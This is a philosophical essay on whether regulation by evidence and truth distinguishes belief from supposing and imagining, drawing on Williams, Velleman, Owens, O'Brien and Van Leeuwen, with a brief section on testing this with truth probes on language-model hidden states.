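# Regulation by Truth as the Mark of Belief, and Whether It Can Be Tested in Language Models

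## Believing, supposing and imagining as ways of taking something to be true

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines belief roughly as regarding something as true. This works as a first definition, but it is too broad. People also regard things as true when they suppose them for the sake of an argument or imagine them in a game, without necessarily believing them. Philosophers have long tried to explain what distinguishes belief from supposing and imagining. According to one influential family of answers, a belief responds, or ought to respond, to signs that its content is true or false, and the other attitudes do not.

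People can have different attitudes to the same proposition, such as that it is raining. A woman in an attic hears drumming on the roof and believes that it is raining. A man in a windowless cellar wonders whether he needs a coat, so he supposes that it is raining. In that case the people coming down the stairs would be wet, but they are dry, so he concludes that it is not raining. A child under a kitchen table imagines that it is raining and holds a colander over a doll's head. A farmer under a cloudless sky wants it to be raining.

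All four attitudes have the same content, that it is raining, but when the four people learn that it isn't, only the believer has to give something up. The woman opens the shutter, sees a neighbour hosing down the tiles, and stops believing that it is raining. The man in the cellar does not have to give up his supposition, since he was trying to show that it was false. The child can see the sun through the window and keeps pretending that it is raining. The farmer wants rain as much as before.

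### Propositions and attitudes

A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it is true or false. Different sentences can express the same proposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Galileo, who asserted in Italian that the earth moves and so expressed a belief that an English speaker can share. An attitude, in the technical sense, is a way of relating to a proposition, which is called the attitude's content. Believing, supposing, imagining, hoping, wanting and fearing are all attitudes. Philosophers disagree about what sort of object a proposition is, but the difference between belief and supposition does not depend on the answer.

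The farmer is the easiest of the four to set apart. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) divide attitudes into cognitive ones, which treat their content as true, and conative ones, which treat it as something to be made true. Many writers draw the same distinction in terms of "direction of fit". The woman's belief should change if it doesn't match the weather, whereas the farmer's desire goes unsatisfied until the weather changes to match it.

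Saying that to believe something is to believe it true does not distinguish belief from desire, because a farmer who wants rain also desires it to be true that it is raining. Shah and Velleman therefore speak of treating or regarding a proposition *as* true, which the farmer does not do in wanting rain. They do not claim that this division covers every attitude. An aversion treats its content as something to prevent, and regret has a content that nobody can now make false.

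### What belief shares with supposition and imagination

Belief, supposition and imagination are therefore all cognitive attitudes. Velleman calls what they share acceptance, which means regarding a proposition as true, in any way and for any purpose. The woman in the attic, the man in the cellar and the child under the table all accept that it is raining. "Regarding as true" cannot just mean "believing to be true", because each belief would then require another belief, in an infinite regress. Shah and Velleman prefer to explain it as a disposition to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the proposition were true, though they add that they do not need this reading for their argument.

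Velleman's term "acceptance" can confuse readers who go on to other philosophers. A course handout on Velleman, Harvard University's *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), points out that L. J. Cohen, Bas van Fraassen and Keith Lehrer all use the term in quite a different sense. A list of contrasts from Andrei Buckareff, quoted in Viedge's *Aiming at Rationality* (2014), illustrates the difference. On that list acceptance, unlike belief, aims at usefulness or success, often varies with a person's purposes, and can be taken up by choice. For Velleman, belief is itself a kind of acceptance, and the problem is to say what distinguishes it from the other kinds.

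To suppose a proposition is to take it as true for the sake of reasoning, without being committed to its truth. In *Suppose for the sake of argument that …*, Fisher (2004) gives the example of an atheist who opens her case by supposing that there is an omniscient God, which she neither asserts nor believes. On what Swanson calls the standard analysis, in *A Friendly Amendment to the Standard Analysis of Supposition*, supposing something means temporarily adding it to the propositions one accepts and reasoning as if one believed it. Swanson thinks this analysis is mostly right but needs a repair. A supposition therefore functions much like a belief in inference while it lasts, but people keep it for a different reason. Shah and Velleman observe that people hold on to an assumption for as long as it serves the inquiry or argument, whether or not it is true.

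The word "imagination" covers more than one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011), following Neil Van Leeuwen, distinguishes imagining as an attitude from imagining as having mental pictures. Someone who reads a news alert that King's College is on fire may picture the flames and also believe the report, so having a mental picture doesn't show that belief is absent. Only imagining as an attitude is a form of acceptance and an alternative to belief.

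Even so, it is a little odd to say that the child under the table regards it as *true* that it is raining, when she knows the rain is made up. The best support for this way of talking comes from how people reason inside a game. The psychologist Alan Leslie invited children to a pretend tea party with empty cups. When they saw one cup tip over, the children treated that cup as empty and the others as still full, just as they would have if they had believed the cups held real tea.

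Children at a pretend tea party do not expect the spilt "tea" to leave the table wet. The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler calls this separation of imagination from belief "quarantine", meaning that what a person imagines has effects within the episode but does not change her view of the actual world. The term also fits supposition, because the reasoner's earlier beliefs should remain in place once the argument is over. Quarantine can be incomplete. A person who has just imagined a monster in a closet may hesitate to open the door, even though she has not come to believe in monsters.

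### Williams's remark that beliefs aim at truth

The slogan behind most of this literature, that beliefs aim at truth, comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams. In his essay *Deciding to believe* (1973), he examined how far believing can depend on the will. He considered only plain factual beliefs, such as the belief that it is raining, and left out religious and moral convictions. Aiming at truth was the first of five features of belief that he discussed. *Believing Against the Evidence*, a book on the ethics of belief, quotes him as offering the phrase only as a rough summary.

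The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* sets out the several points Williams was summarising. First, people assess beliefs, unlike other states of mind, as true or false. A child makes a mistake by believing that snow is black, but not by imagining it. Second, to believe a proposition is to believe that it is true. Third, someone who says "I believe that it is raining" is generally making a qualified claim that it is raining. This is why nobody could sensibly assert "I believe that it is raining, but it is not raining", even though the sentence does not strictly contradict itself. The oddity disappears if "I assume" replaces "I believe".

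Not all of these points help distinguish belief from similar attitudes. Engel (2005) argues in *Truth and the Aim of Belief* that the middle one hardly helps at all, because it holds of so many attitudes. To hope that it is raining, for example, is to hope that this is true, and the same goes for wishing. The point about assessment helps more, since it at least separates believing from imagining. Later philosophers mostly use the slogan for a single feature that would distinguish belief from every other attitude, instead of for a bundle of points, but they disagree about what that feature is.

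Williams spent little more than two paragraphs on his remark about truth, according to Timothy Chan, whom Viedge quotes. He used it to argue that nobody can believe at will. If a person could acquire a belief just by deciding to, she could acquire it whether or not it was true, and she would know this. It is then unclear how she could think of the result as a belief, as something that purports to represent reality. The remark has lasted better than the argument, which has been criticized on many grounds.

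### Three claims inside the slogan

The slogan "belief aims at truth" is a metaphor, since beliefs do not literally aim at anything, as Engel points out. It can express at least three different claims, and an argument for one may not support the others. Stating these claims requires two more terms.

Evidence for or against a proposition is anything that indicates whether it is true. Drumming on the roof is evidence of rain, and a dry pavement is evidence against it. A large prize for believing that it is raining may give someone a motive to try, but it is not evidence, since the prize would be the same whether or not it was raining. Regulation, in Shah and Velleman's sense, covers how an attitude forms, changes and ends.

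Truth-regulation is the claim that evidence in fact regulates belief. People tend to form a belief when they meet evidence for it, hold it more firmly when they meet more, and drop it when the evidence goes against it. Because the claim describes how beliefs behave, observation can support or undermine it, and the regulation can be stronger or weaker. Shah and Velleman accept that wishful thinking sometimes influences what people believe, and they conclude that the regulation must be loose enough to allow this.

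The thesis that belief aims at truth goes further. It holds that believing something involves accepting it with the aim of accepting it only if it is true. Velleman, who based his definition of belief on this idea, allowed that the aim could belong either to the person, when she deliberately makes up her mind, or to a cognitive system within her that evolution or training has designed to accept only truths.

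Under the truth norm, a belief is correct if and only if its content is true. This standard doesn't imply anything about how often beliefs meet it or what happens in the believer's mind.

Owens (2003), in *Does belief have an aim?*, uses lying to distinguish being subject to a norm of truth from aiming at truth. A false assertion is incorrect, but liars make genuine assertions while aiming to say something false. So an act can be subject to a standard of truth even if the person performing it is not trying to meet that standard. The norm alone does not settle whether belief is like assertion in this respect.

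Whether a belief is regulated by evidence is also a separate question from whether it meets the norm of correctness. A bride may be sure that tomorrow will be dry because she cannot bear the thought of rain at her wedding, while her sister, who has studied every forecast, expects a downpour. If the day turns out dry, the bride's belief was correct, though it was based on little evidence, and her sister's was incorrect despite her care. A fact about how beliefs behave does not establish how they ought to behave, a distinction that Helton draws for responsiveness to evidence in *The Revisability View of Belief*. Velleman used to derive the standard of correctness from the aim of belief, but gave up the derivation when Shah objected that the way an attitude is regulated does not necessarily determine how it ought to turn out.

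### Language models and the reading of hidden states

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The model processes text in a series of stages, called layers, and at each layer it represents a piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, a few thousand numbers fix a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property of the text from these points. To make a probe for truth, researchers usually train it on the hidden states of statements they already know to be true or false. If the true statements lie towards one end of a straight line through the space and the false ones towards the other, the direction of that line is called a truth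 direction.

Researchers can use measurements to investigate part of this philosophical question in a language model, although they can't look inside a person and read off how she holds the proposition that it is raining. They can give the model evidence for or against rain, tell it to suppose that it is raining, or give it a story in which it rains, and record how far the probe's reading moves each time. A reading that followed the evidence but didn't move under the supposition or the story would behave as truth-regulation requires of belief. A reading that moved just as far in every case would look more like a sign of acceptance in general. These measurements bear most directly on regulation. It is harder to use them to establish whether anything in the model has truth as its aim, and they can't show by themselves that a state is incorrect when its content is false.

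## The view that belief is whatever guides action

If the woman in the attic has washing on the line, she will run to bring it in when she hears the drumming, while the child under the table, who only imagines rain, will leave it there. Some philosophers think this difference is enough to tell belief from imagining. They hold that to believe it is raining is to be disposed to act on it, and they define belief without mentioning evidence or a norm of truth.

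### What the view claims and why it appeals

This is the motivational view of belief, on which an attitude is a belief if it disposes a person to behave in ways that would help satisfy her desires if its content were true. *Imagination and the motivational view of belief* (O'Brien 2005) takes this statement of the view from Velleman, who opposes it. The woman wants dry clothes, and fetching the washing would satisfy that desire if it were raining. The definition uses "true" only to match behaviour with content, and doesn't require the attitude to form or change in response to the facts.

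On the original wording, wondering whether it is raining would count as a belief if it led someone to form the belief that it is, and that belief then led her to go outside. O'Brien therefore requires the attitude to affect action by itself, relative to a fixed background of desires.

The view is attractive, she says, because it would give an informative reduction of belief, explaining it in terms of something else. That suits functionalists, who define each kind of mental state by its typical causes and effects. The view also fits the usual way of explaining actions. The philosopher Donald Davidson, quoted in *Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action* (2026), pointed out that saying an action appealed to someone explains little unless we also say what about it appealed to them. The woman's desire for dry clothes doesn't explain her running downstairs until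 we add her belief that this will keep them dry.

Decision theory gives the view a mathematical form, although it deals in degrees of belief. A decision theorist describes a person by the probabilities she gives to states of the world and the values she places on outcomes, and assumes that she picks the option with the highest expected value. Suppose a walker values a dry walk with free hands at 10, a walk with an umbrella at 6 in any weather, and a soaking at 0. If her probability for rain is r, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 10(1 − r) and taking it is worth 6, so she prefers to take it only if r is above 0.4. Anyone who knows her values can therefore learn something about r by seeing whether she takes the umbrella, and can narrow it further from her choices at other stakes. Frank Ramsey proposed measuring degrees of belief from choices in the 1920s. Someone who works this way will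 naturally think of a belief as whatever plays the role of these probabilities in choice. Researchers who ask whether a language model *uses* a representation in producing its answers apply a related standard.

The view also explains irrational belief easily. A bride may have almost no evidence that her wedding day will be dry, but if she is certain of it and has sent back the marquee, nobody doubts that she believes it. Her belief is harder to explain on an account that ties belief closely to evidence.

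### Velleman's argument from pretence

Velleman objects that the definition is too broad. He explains acceptance in general as a disposition to behave as if a proposition were true, and supposing and imagining are forms of acceptance. So supposing or imagining that it is raining can also dispose people to behave as if it were, though the definition was meant to pick out only belief.

A defender of the motivational view can reject that explanation of acceptance, since it just applies her definition of belief more widely. Velleman therefore needs examples, and he spends most of his discussion on them.

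The main example is a child who pretends to be an elephant. He imagines that a nearby chair is a pail of water, wishes for a drink, and swings his arm towards the chair as if it were a trunk. The standard explanation would be that he wants to behave like an elephant and believes that elephants drink in this way. The seminar handout from Harvard University lists three reasons Velleman gives for rejecting this explanation. It makes the child an impersonator who never enters the fiction. It can't account for the new ways of pretending that children invent. It also implies that pretending should improve as children learn to tell fact from fiction, but children pretend better than adults even though they are worse at telling the two apart. Velleman thinks that the child's imagined thought that here is a pail of water, together with his wish for a drink, moves his arm directly, as a belief and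 a desire would.

Velleman also describes a man who imagines talking to his boss and says aloud what the boss can do with his report, and a woman in a psychoanalytic case who fantasises that a tablecloth is the sheet from her wedding night and arranges it so that the stain shows. In a third case, taken from Hume, a man hanging at a great height in a metal cage knows that it is secure but imagines falling and clings to the bars. These cases are weaker than the elephant case, because the motivational view is about intentional action, and Velleman himself allows that some behaviour of this sort is neither fully intentional nor unintentional. Van Leeuwen, in *The Motivational Role of Belief*, thinks the man in the cage clings by reflex when he sees the ground far below.

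Adults who imagine a bear on the seminar table don't run for the door, though none of them wants to be eaten. This is a problem for the claim that imagining and believing have the same tendency to produce action. Velleman replies that these adults also believe there is no bear, and that this belief counteracts the imagining. He adds that people learn as they grow up to suppress the pull of unrealistic thoughts. But if the two attitudes have the same tendency to produce action, it is unclear why the belief should override the imagining so reliably. The handout raises a version of this objection. Because Velleman distinguishes the two attitudes only by how they are regulated, he has little basis for explaining why their effects differ once a person has both.

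A defender of the motivational view might reply that beliefs move people together with desires, while imaginings move them together with wishes. Velleman answers that the man in the cage has a real desire not to fall, and that a person who buys a lottery ticket may act on a belief and a mere wish. He also asks what makes one pair a belief and a desire rather than an imagining and a wish. The handout objects that Velleman faces the same question, since he also relies on a distinction between desires and wishes and says little about it.

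If the examples work, all forms of acceptance guide action, so something else must distinguish belief from the others. Velleman proposes that belief is distinguished by being regulated for truth.

### Whether imagining moves anyone by itself

O'Brien agrees that the child acts on what he imagines and that he isn't trying to produce a convincing elephant, but she denies that his imagining moves him the way a belief would.

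A child can daydream about being an elephant without moving from his chair. To act out the daydream, he must want to, and he must connect the imagined scene with real objects. To pretend that the elephant is lowering its trunk into a pail, for example, he must let his arm stand for the trunk and a chair for the pail, and he must believe that he has an arm and that the chair is within reach. O'Brien concludes that imagining has a different motivational role from belief, because it leads to such action only with the help of beliefs about what is really there.

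Velleman could answer that the relevant imaginings already make the connection, such as imagining of this arm that it is a trunk. O'Brien replies that if she really came to believe that she was an elephant, she would resign from her job and buy a new bed, but she feels no urge to do these things when she imagines it. She also doubts that the child regards it as true that his arm is a trunk, since nothing could be both. He seems to be seeing his arm *as* a trunk, much as people see a cloud as a camel. She adds that even these imaginings lead to action only if he has beliefs about his arm and the chair.

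The last reply is less decisive than it looks, because beliefs also need other beliefs before they lead to action. The woman's belief that it is raining sends her downstairs only because she believes the washing is outside. O'Brien also needs to show that imagining always depends on a different kind of attitude, one tied to the actual world, whereas belief does not. The elephant example supports this further claim.

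She then finds an ambiguity in Velleman's general argument. "Behaving as if it were raining" can mean behaving as one does when one takes it to be raining, or behaving *merely* as if it were raining, when one doesn't take it to be. Imagining does not produce the first kind of behaviour and belief does not produce the second, so the two attitudes don't share a role on either reading.

This defeats Velleman's argument, but the view he was attacking still has problems. O'Brien thinks there could be states more primitive than belief that guide a creature's behaviour just as beliefs do, even though the creature does not regard anything as true. In her view, regarding something as true means being responsive to norms of rationality, and having the right effects on behaviour doesn't obviously guarantee that. Her repaired reading is also nearly circular, because it defines believing that it is raining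 as being disposed to act as one does when one takes it to be actually raining, and taking it to be raining is almost the same as believing it.

Other philosophers have tried to explain action without giving imagination any causal role. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose that a pretender forms a conditional belief about what would happen if the pretence were true, and wants to behave in a similar way. In *Imagination Is Where the Action Is* (2011), Van Leeuwen recalls two comic improvisers who were acting out a duel when they suddenly pretended to mount pterodactyls and joust. The conditional account implies that at least one of them believed he would mount a pterodactyl if he were in a duel, but surely neither believed this. *Believing Where the Action Is*, a reply to Van Leeuwen, largely accepts his criticism but applies it only to this theory, leaving open whether another combination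 of belief and desire could explain pretence.

### Beliefs about the setting

Van Leeuwen's own account comes closest to giving the motivational view what it needs, which is a way to distinguish belief from imagining by its role in action. He agrees with Velleman that imagining can combine directly with desire to produce action, and that the usual definition therefore fails to separate the two. But he thinks Velleman was wrong to infer that no fuller description of belief's role in action could separate them.

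In his counterexample, Josh's uncle owned a beach house and a small inland house in a district full of rats. Josh inherits one and daydreams about the other. He looks for deals on grills and surfboards if he inherits the beach house, and for an exterminator if he inherits the inland one. He imagines in each case what he believes in the other, but his behaviour follows his beliefs, so belief and imagination can't have all the same effects. Velleman could retreat to the weaker claim that imagining sometimes fits the abstract formula, but this wouldn't show that belief has no distinctive role in action.

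Van Leeuwen describes belief's role in guiding action as being the "practical ground" of the other attitudes, which involves three things. Beliefs can guide action in every setting, whereas imaginings guide it only in certain settings, such as a game. Beliefs also represent which setting one is in. Finally, when someone chooses to act on what she imagines, she bases that choice on her beliefs.

Van Leeuwen illustrates this with a game from his childhood. He and his friend Chris were pretending to be heroes in a magical kingdom, stabbing monsters with sticks, when Chris called out from a field of mud that he was stuck. Van Leeuwen told him to use his magic powers. Chris said that he was *really* stuck, and Van Leeuwen forgot the monsters and went to pull him out. His imaginings could guide his actions while he believed that they were playing, but stopped doing so once he believed that Chris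 was in trouble.

The account also covers assumptions, where Velleman's examples are much less help. Van Leeuwen borrows Michael Bratman's case of a builder who assumes, when drawing up a budget, that there will be no good deals on materials, although he suspects that there will be. The assumption guides serious action without any make-believe, and a decision theorist who saw only the budget would misjudge what the builder thinks about prices. The builder relies on the assumption because he believes that he is budgeting and that caution will give better results, but in conversation he goes back to what he suspects.

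The case also counts somewhat against the claim that beliefs guide action in every setting. While he budgets, the builder leaves his real opinion about prices out of his calculations, so "available" has to mean something weaker than "in use". Van Leeuwen supports the claim better with a regress argument. An attitude that works only in some settings needs another state to represent the setting. If that state also worked only in some settings, it would need a third, and so on without end. A finite mind must therefore have some representations of its setting that don't depend on the setting in this way, and those are beliefs.

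This does restore a mark of belief without mentioning truth. Van Leeuwen limits it to mentally healthy people, because he interviewed a woman with severe obsessive compulsive disorder who felt compelled to say prayers in sequences of five to protect her family from accidents, although she said she knew the accidents wouldn't happen. He also suspects that some version of the thesis that belief aims at truth is correct. His own example suggests why it is hard to leave truth out of an account of belief. A boy who went on believing that it was all a game, whatever Chris shouted, would have left him in the mud. The boy would still have had a belief by Van Leeuwen's definition, but beliefs about the setting are useful for managing pretence only if they generally change when the facts do.

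How pretence gets started remains in dispute. *Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action* raises the objection that a mental image, even together with a desire, doesn't explain why someone begins to act on it or picks one movement over another. It proposes that people can *feel* that a way of acting is right without believing that it is, and that this feeling can motivate them to do what they imagine, as a belief would.

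### Belief's part in reasoning

Velleman holds that people seldom act on what they imagine because an opposing belief, which happens to accompany the imagining, blocks its effects. Glüer and Wikforss (2013) argue in *Aiming at Truth* that the opposing belief is not there by accident. A child who imagines that a chair is a pail of water normally believes that it isn't one, whereas hardly anyone can believe that it is a pail while knowing that it is a chair. They also doubt that children learn to inhibit these effects, because children seem to know that they are pretending from about fifteen months, when they first begin to pretend.

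They consider what people infer as well as how they act. Someone who believes there is water in the pail expects it to quench her thirst, whereas quarantine keeps the pretending child from expecting the chair to do so. Quarantine also affects behaviour. A person who wants to fly and imagines that she is an eagle is not thereby moved to jump off a cliff.

Glüer and Wikforss accept that imagining may help to explain pretence, and that some beliefs respond poorly to evidence. They therefore propose that belief is marked by its whole functional role, not only by its effects on action. Belief responds to evidence, and it gives people reasons both for action and for further beliefs. This is a return to functionalism, but to a broader kind than the motivational view, and it reconnects belief with truth through the response to evidence. Velleman requires something more, such as a mechanism designed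 to track the truth, but Glüer and Wikforss think it is enough that beliefs by and large respond to evidence. They leave open how responsive any single belief must be, and the bride's certainty about her wedding day responds very little to evidence.

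## The view that belief is acceptance regulated for truth

Glüer and Wikforss require only that beliefs by and large respond to evidence. Velleman's *On the Aim of Belief* (2000) tries to explain why they do. He argues that a belief differs from a supposition or an imagining with the same content because the person accepts that content with a different aim.

### Accepting something only if it is true

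On this view, to believe that it is raining is to accept that it is raining, with the aim of accepting it only if it is true. The seminar handout from Harvard University summarizes the view by calling belief "truth-directed acceptance".

The aim of belief concerns one proposition at a time. The man in the windowless cellar who supposes that it is raining also cares about the truth, since he wants to know whether he needs a coat. But he isn't trying to accept "it is raining" only if it is raining. He accepts it to see what would follow, and his supposition serves that purpose even if he finds that it is false. Velleman, as Engel quotes him, therefore calls the aim of belief "more narrow and immediate" than an interest in the truth in general.

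Fantasy has different aims again. Owens points out that someone who imagines that she has been elected President may succeed completely if the imagining is gratifying, or just distracting. Someone who supposes that her house has an extension to work out whether she would like one doesn't need the extension to exist.

A person can also move from one attitude to another while the content stays the same. Suppose the people coming down the cellar stairs had been soaked. The man would still have accepted that it was raining, but now because their coats were wet, and he would have stopped accepting it if he had learned of a burst pipe in the hall. On Velleman's view, a belief would have replaced his supposition because his aim in accepting the proposition would have changed.

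Because of the words "only if", the aim requires believers to avoid error but, as Owens stresses, not to seek out truths. A person doesn't pursue it by adopting a groundless belief that will lead her to many true ones. She can also pursue it badly, just as a poor shot still aims at the target. So the bride who is sure, on almost no evidence, that her wedding day will be dry may still count as a believer.

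Velleman considers whether belief might aim at something other than truth. If it aimed at knowledge, he argues, a true belief without justification would be incorrect, but the bride's belief is correct if the day turns out dry. If it aimed at practical success, a useful false belief would not be incorrect. The handout notes that both arguments assume that the aim of belief determines when a belief is correct.

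### By intention or by mechanism

Sometimes the person herself aims at the truth. A woman planning a picnic asks whether it will rain, wanting to accept whichever answer is true. She reads the forecast and looks at the sky, accepts the answer they support, and keeps accepting it until something counts against it. Her intention governs how her acceptance forms and how long it lasts, and for Velleman this makes the acceptance a belief.

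People form most of their beliefs without any such project. The woman in the attic hears drumming on the roof and believes it is raining before she has asked herself anything. In her case, the aim belongs to the cognitive system Velleman describes, which regulates what she accepts without her intending it to.

The handout describes several counterexamples that it credits to a critic named Rosen, including one to the intentional version. A history teacher tells a pupil to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. The pupil therefore intends to imagine only what is true, but imagining the battle is not believing anything about it. Velleman could reply that the pupil is only forming mental pictures, which are not a kind of acceptance. This reply is not fully convincing, because the pupil might also imagine *that* the ground was wet that morning, without picturing it.

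Another counterexample, concerning the mechanism, is visual appearance. Natural selection designed the visual system to represent things mostly as they are, but how things look to a person is not a belief. Two lines may look unequal to someone who has measured them and believes they are equal. To avoid this counterexample, Velleman would have to deny that a visual appearance involves regarding anything as true.

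Evolution may also have given people mechanisms that lead them away from the truth, making them see predators too readily or overestimate their own popularity. The results are plainly beliefs. Velleman replies that a state influenced by such mechanisms can still be a belief as long as truth-seeking mechanisms also regulate it, and that even these beliefs respond, though imperfectly, to indications of truth. This reply makes regulation a matter of degree, and Shah later raised a dilemma about how strong it has to be.

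### What the aim would explain

Velleman's definition gives a reason for Williams's claim that nobody can believe at will. Owens, who rejects the definition, explains the reason by comparing believing to shooting at a goal, which nobody can do without trying to hit it. A player offered $1 million to shoot at the goal by deliberately throwing the ball into the stands can't comply, because throwing it there isn't shooting at the goal. Similarly, a man who accepts that he is a foot taller than he is, because the thought gives him confidence, is not trying to accept it only if it is true. He may be imagining or pretending, but he does not believe it.

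Under this explanation, a person could still use hypnosis or drugs to give himself a belief because it would be nice to have. But he can't acquire it directly for that reason while fully aware of what he is doing.

Engel quotes another reason from Williams, which suits the mechanism better. People normally come to believe plain facts about their surroundings *because* those facts are true, through working eyes and ears. A state that someone could enter by choice would lack this connection with the world.

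The aim would also explain why a false belief is a failure and a false supposition is not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows a comparison from Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen. An act counts as concealing something partly because its goal is that nobody finds the thing, so if somebody does, the act has failed by concealment's own standard. In the same way, belief aims at truth, so a false belief fails by belief's own standard. The man in the cellar wanted to show that his supposition was false, so its falsehood was not a failure.

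Finally, the aim might explain why evidence bears on belief in a way that benefits do not. Whiting (2013) says in *Reasons for Belief, Reasons for Action, the Aim of Belief* that people treat something as a reason to believe a proposition only if it seems to them to be evidence for it. But it isn't obvious why they should. If a woman hears rain on the roof and someone offers her a huge prize for believing that it is dry, the aim would have to explain why she should treat the sound, but not the prize, as a reason for belief.

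In Owens's reconstruction of the answer, the woman counts as believing either proposition only if she accepts it with the aim of accepting it only if it is true. Anyone who has an aim has reason to take the means to it. The sound helps her tell which proposition she can accept without failing in her aim, and the prize does not. This argument explains only why evidence, once a person has it, has authority over what she believes. It doesn't explain what counts as evidence, since it assumes that such sounds indicate rain. The argument is attractive because the authority of evidence over belief would be the same ordinary kind that a map has for someone who wants to reach the coast.

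### Owens's comparison with guessing

Owens agrees that this would be a good explanation if believing were the pursuit of a goal. To show that it isn't, he compares it with guessing, which he thinks does aim at truth. Someone who isn't trying to get the answer right is not guessing. Nobody can sincerely guess that he is seven feet tall when he knows he is nowhere near it, even for $1 million.

People who pursue a goal weigh it against their other goals. Owens imagines a quizmaster offering him $1 million for giving the population of the world to within ten million. He has no idea of the answer, but he would be foolish not to guess, because he can't win if he stays silent. In a quiz with many questions and a series of clues to each, he might do better to wait for more clues before answering, though not for too long. In each case, how much evidence he needs depends on what else he wants. Owens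 concludes that a guess, like any other action, is reasonable when it has the highest expected utility.

Belief doesn't work like this. With $1 million at stake and no evidence, Owens can reasonably *guess* that the population is above some figure, but he can't reasonably *believe* it. A defender of the aim might say that believers care more than guessers about avoiding error. Owens finds this implausible, and some arithmetic shows why. Let q be the chance of being right, M the prize for a correct answer, and E the cost of a mistake, measured in money. Answering is worthwhile if qM is greater than (1 − q)E. When q is one half, a person should hold back only if E is greater than M, so anyone who stays agnostic would have to regard a harmless mistake about population as worse than losing $1 million. A big enough prize would outweigh any value of E, but no prize makes it reasonable to believe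 something without evidence.

The defender might answer that only intellectual goals count here, such as avoiding error and having a comprehensive view of the world. Owens doubts that anyone can separate these from practical goals, because how much a person wants an opinion on a matter depends on how much it affects her. Even if the separation worked, it would undermine the original explanation, which was that evidence has authority over us because it is a means to something we want. If most of what we want is irrelevant, that authority is as puzzling as before.

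Owens also compares people's control over how they pursue an aim with their control over what they believe. A stamp collector who wants only Penny Blacks checks a stamp and asks for its papers. Eventually she decides that she has investigated enough and will never own any stamps if she goes on like this, so she buys it. A believer also has to balance the risk of error against the disadvantage of having no opinion, but she can't make herself believe by reflecting that it is time to make up her mind. Owens concludes that saying belief aims at truth only repeats that a belief must be true to be correct.

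Engel agrees that guessing is a problem for the intentional version, but he concludes that knowledge sets the standard for belief, which would explain why a lucky guess is good enough as a guess but not as a belief. Owens had already considered the idea that belief aims at knowledge and objected that it doesn't explain how much evidence a belief needs. Knowing something requires believing it reasonably, so to apply this standard we must already know how much evidence makes a belief reasonable.

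### Attempts to weigh the aim

Defenders of the view that belief aims at truth have looked for cases where people do weigh that aim against others. Steglich-Petersen (2017), in *Weighing the Aim of Belief Again*, describes a teacher who wonders whether to find out which pupil broke a window. She would like to know, but she would then have to scold the culprit, so she weighs the aim of believing the truth about the window against another aim and may decide to leave the matter alone. If she does take up the question, she has committed herself to believing a given pupil guilty if and only if the pupil is guilty, and the unpleasantness of scolding no longer bears on the answer. He compares her to someone who has resolved to go to a restaurant if and only if it has good reviews. While that person is carrying out the resolution, only the reviews matter.

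Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2017), in *Another Defence of Owens's Exclusivity Objection to Beliefs Having Aims*, reply that the teacher is deciding whether to adopt an aim, so the aim is not yet guiding her. They also point to a difference from ordinary conditional aims. Someone who has resolved to run only if it is sunny can change her mind and run in the rain, but she can't believe a proposition after asking whether it is true and finding that it isn't.

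That difference doesn't prove much by itself. Running in the rain is still running, whereas throwing a ball into the stands is not shooting at the goal, yet shooting clearly has an aim. If the aim is part of what makes an attitude a belief, a person who gives up that aim can still accept the proposition, but she will be supposing or pretending that it is true, not believing it.

Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof have a better argument. The inventors of a game may choose its rules to make it enjoyable, but players who follow the rules don't weigh enjoyment against anything when they make a move. Similarly, even if people weigh the aim of truth before they take up a question, this doesn't show that the aim guides them while they answer it. By contrast, after the player with the ball has decided to shoot, he still weighs whether he is close enough and whether to risk a shot now. Owens finds this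 sort of weighing in guessing, but it is absent from the teacher's decision.

McHugh (2013), in *The Illusion of Exclusivity*, looks for weighing within deliberation. He denies that only considerations of truth can move someone who is deciding what to believe. Atkinson (2018), in *On belief*, discusses McHugh's example of a person who has enough evidence that a friend is guilty of something. On McHugh's view, she may believe it or withhold belief, and the friendship can be her reason for withholding it. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Aims and Exclusivity*, answers that such considerations only change the standard a belief has to meet. The friendship can make someone demand more proof, but it is not a reason to think the friend innocent. McHugh's example suggests that practical concerns affect believers more than the $1 million case implies, but it is not a case in which a benefit makes up for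 missing evidence, as the prize does for the guesser.

Shah and Velleman have a different reply to the point about control. They say people can choose when to guess, but can't choose in the same way when to believe, because a guess is an act and a belief is a state. This also explains why the stamp collector has more control than the believer, since buying is an act. But it doesn't explain why someone making up her mind can't count a prize in favour of a proposition.

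Unwanted beliefs are even harder for the intentional version to explain. The Internet Encyclopedia credits Kelly with the observation that people form beliefs about matters that don't interest them, and even about matters on which they would rather have no belief. Atkinson gives the example of a football fan who is trying to avoid last night's result, turns to the wrong page of the newspaper, sees the score and immediately believes it. Steglich-Petersen's teacher would be in the same position if she decided not to investigate the broken window and then saw a boy with a catapult standing over the glass. Neither intends to accept the truth on the matter, so if an aim regulates what they come to believe, it must come from something other than their intentions.

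### Whether a mechanism can have an aim

The cognitive-system version of the view handles these cases well. The fan's system is designed to register what reliable newspapers report, whatever she would prefer. This version also escapes Owens's objection, which concerns purposes that people weigh when they deliberate, because a system that only has a function doesn't deliberate. Kidneys filter blood whether or not their owner wants them to, and filtering is still their function. On this version, a prize fails to produce belief because the system doesn't respond to prizes, and a person can't choose when she comes to believe something because the system determines when she does.

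But the system explains less than the intention did. On the intentional version, evidence had authority because it was a means to one of the believer's ends. Evolution can give part of her a function without making it one of her ends. The function of her kidneys gives her a reason to drink water only if she cares about her health, and likewise the function of her cognitive system would give her a reason to follow the evidence only if she cared about being right. Yet she ought to believe what the evidence supports even when, like the football fan, she doesn't care about being right.

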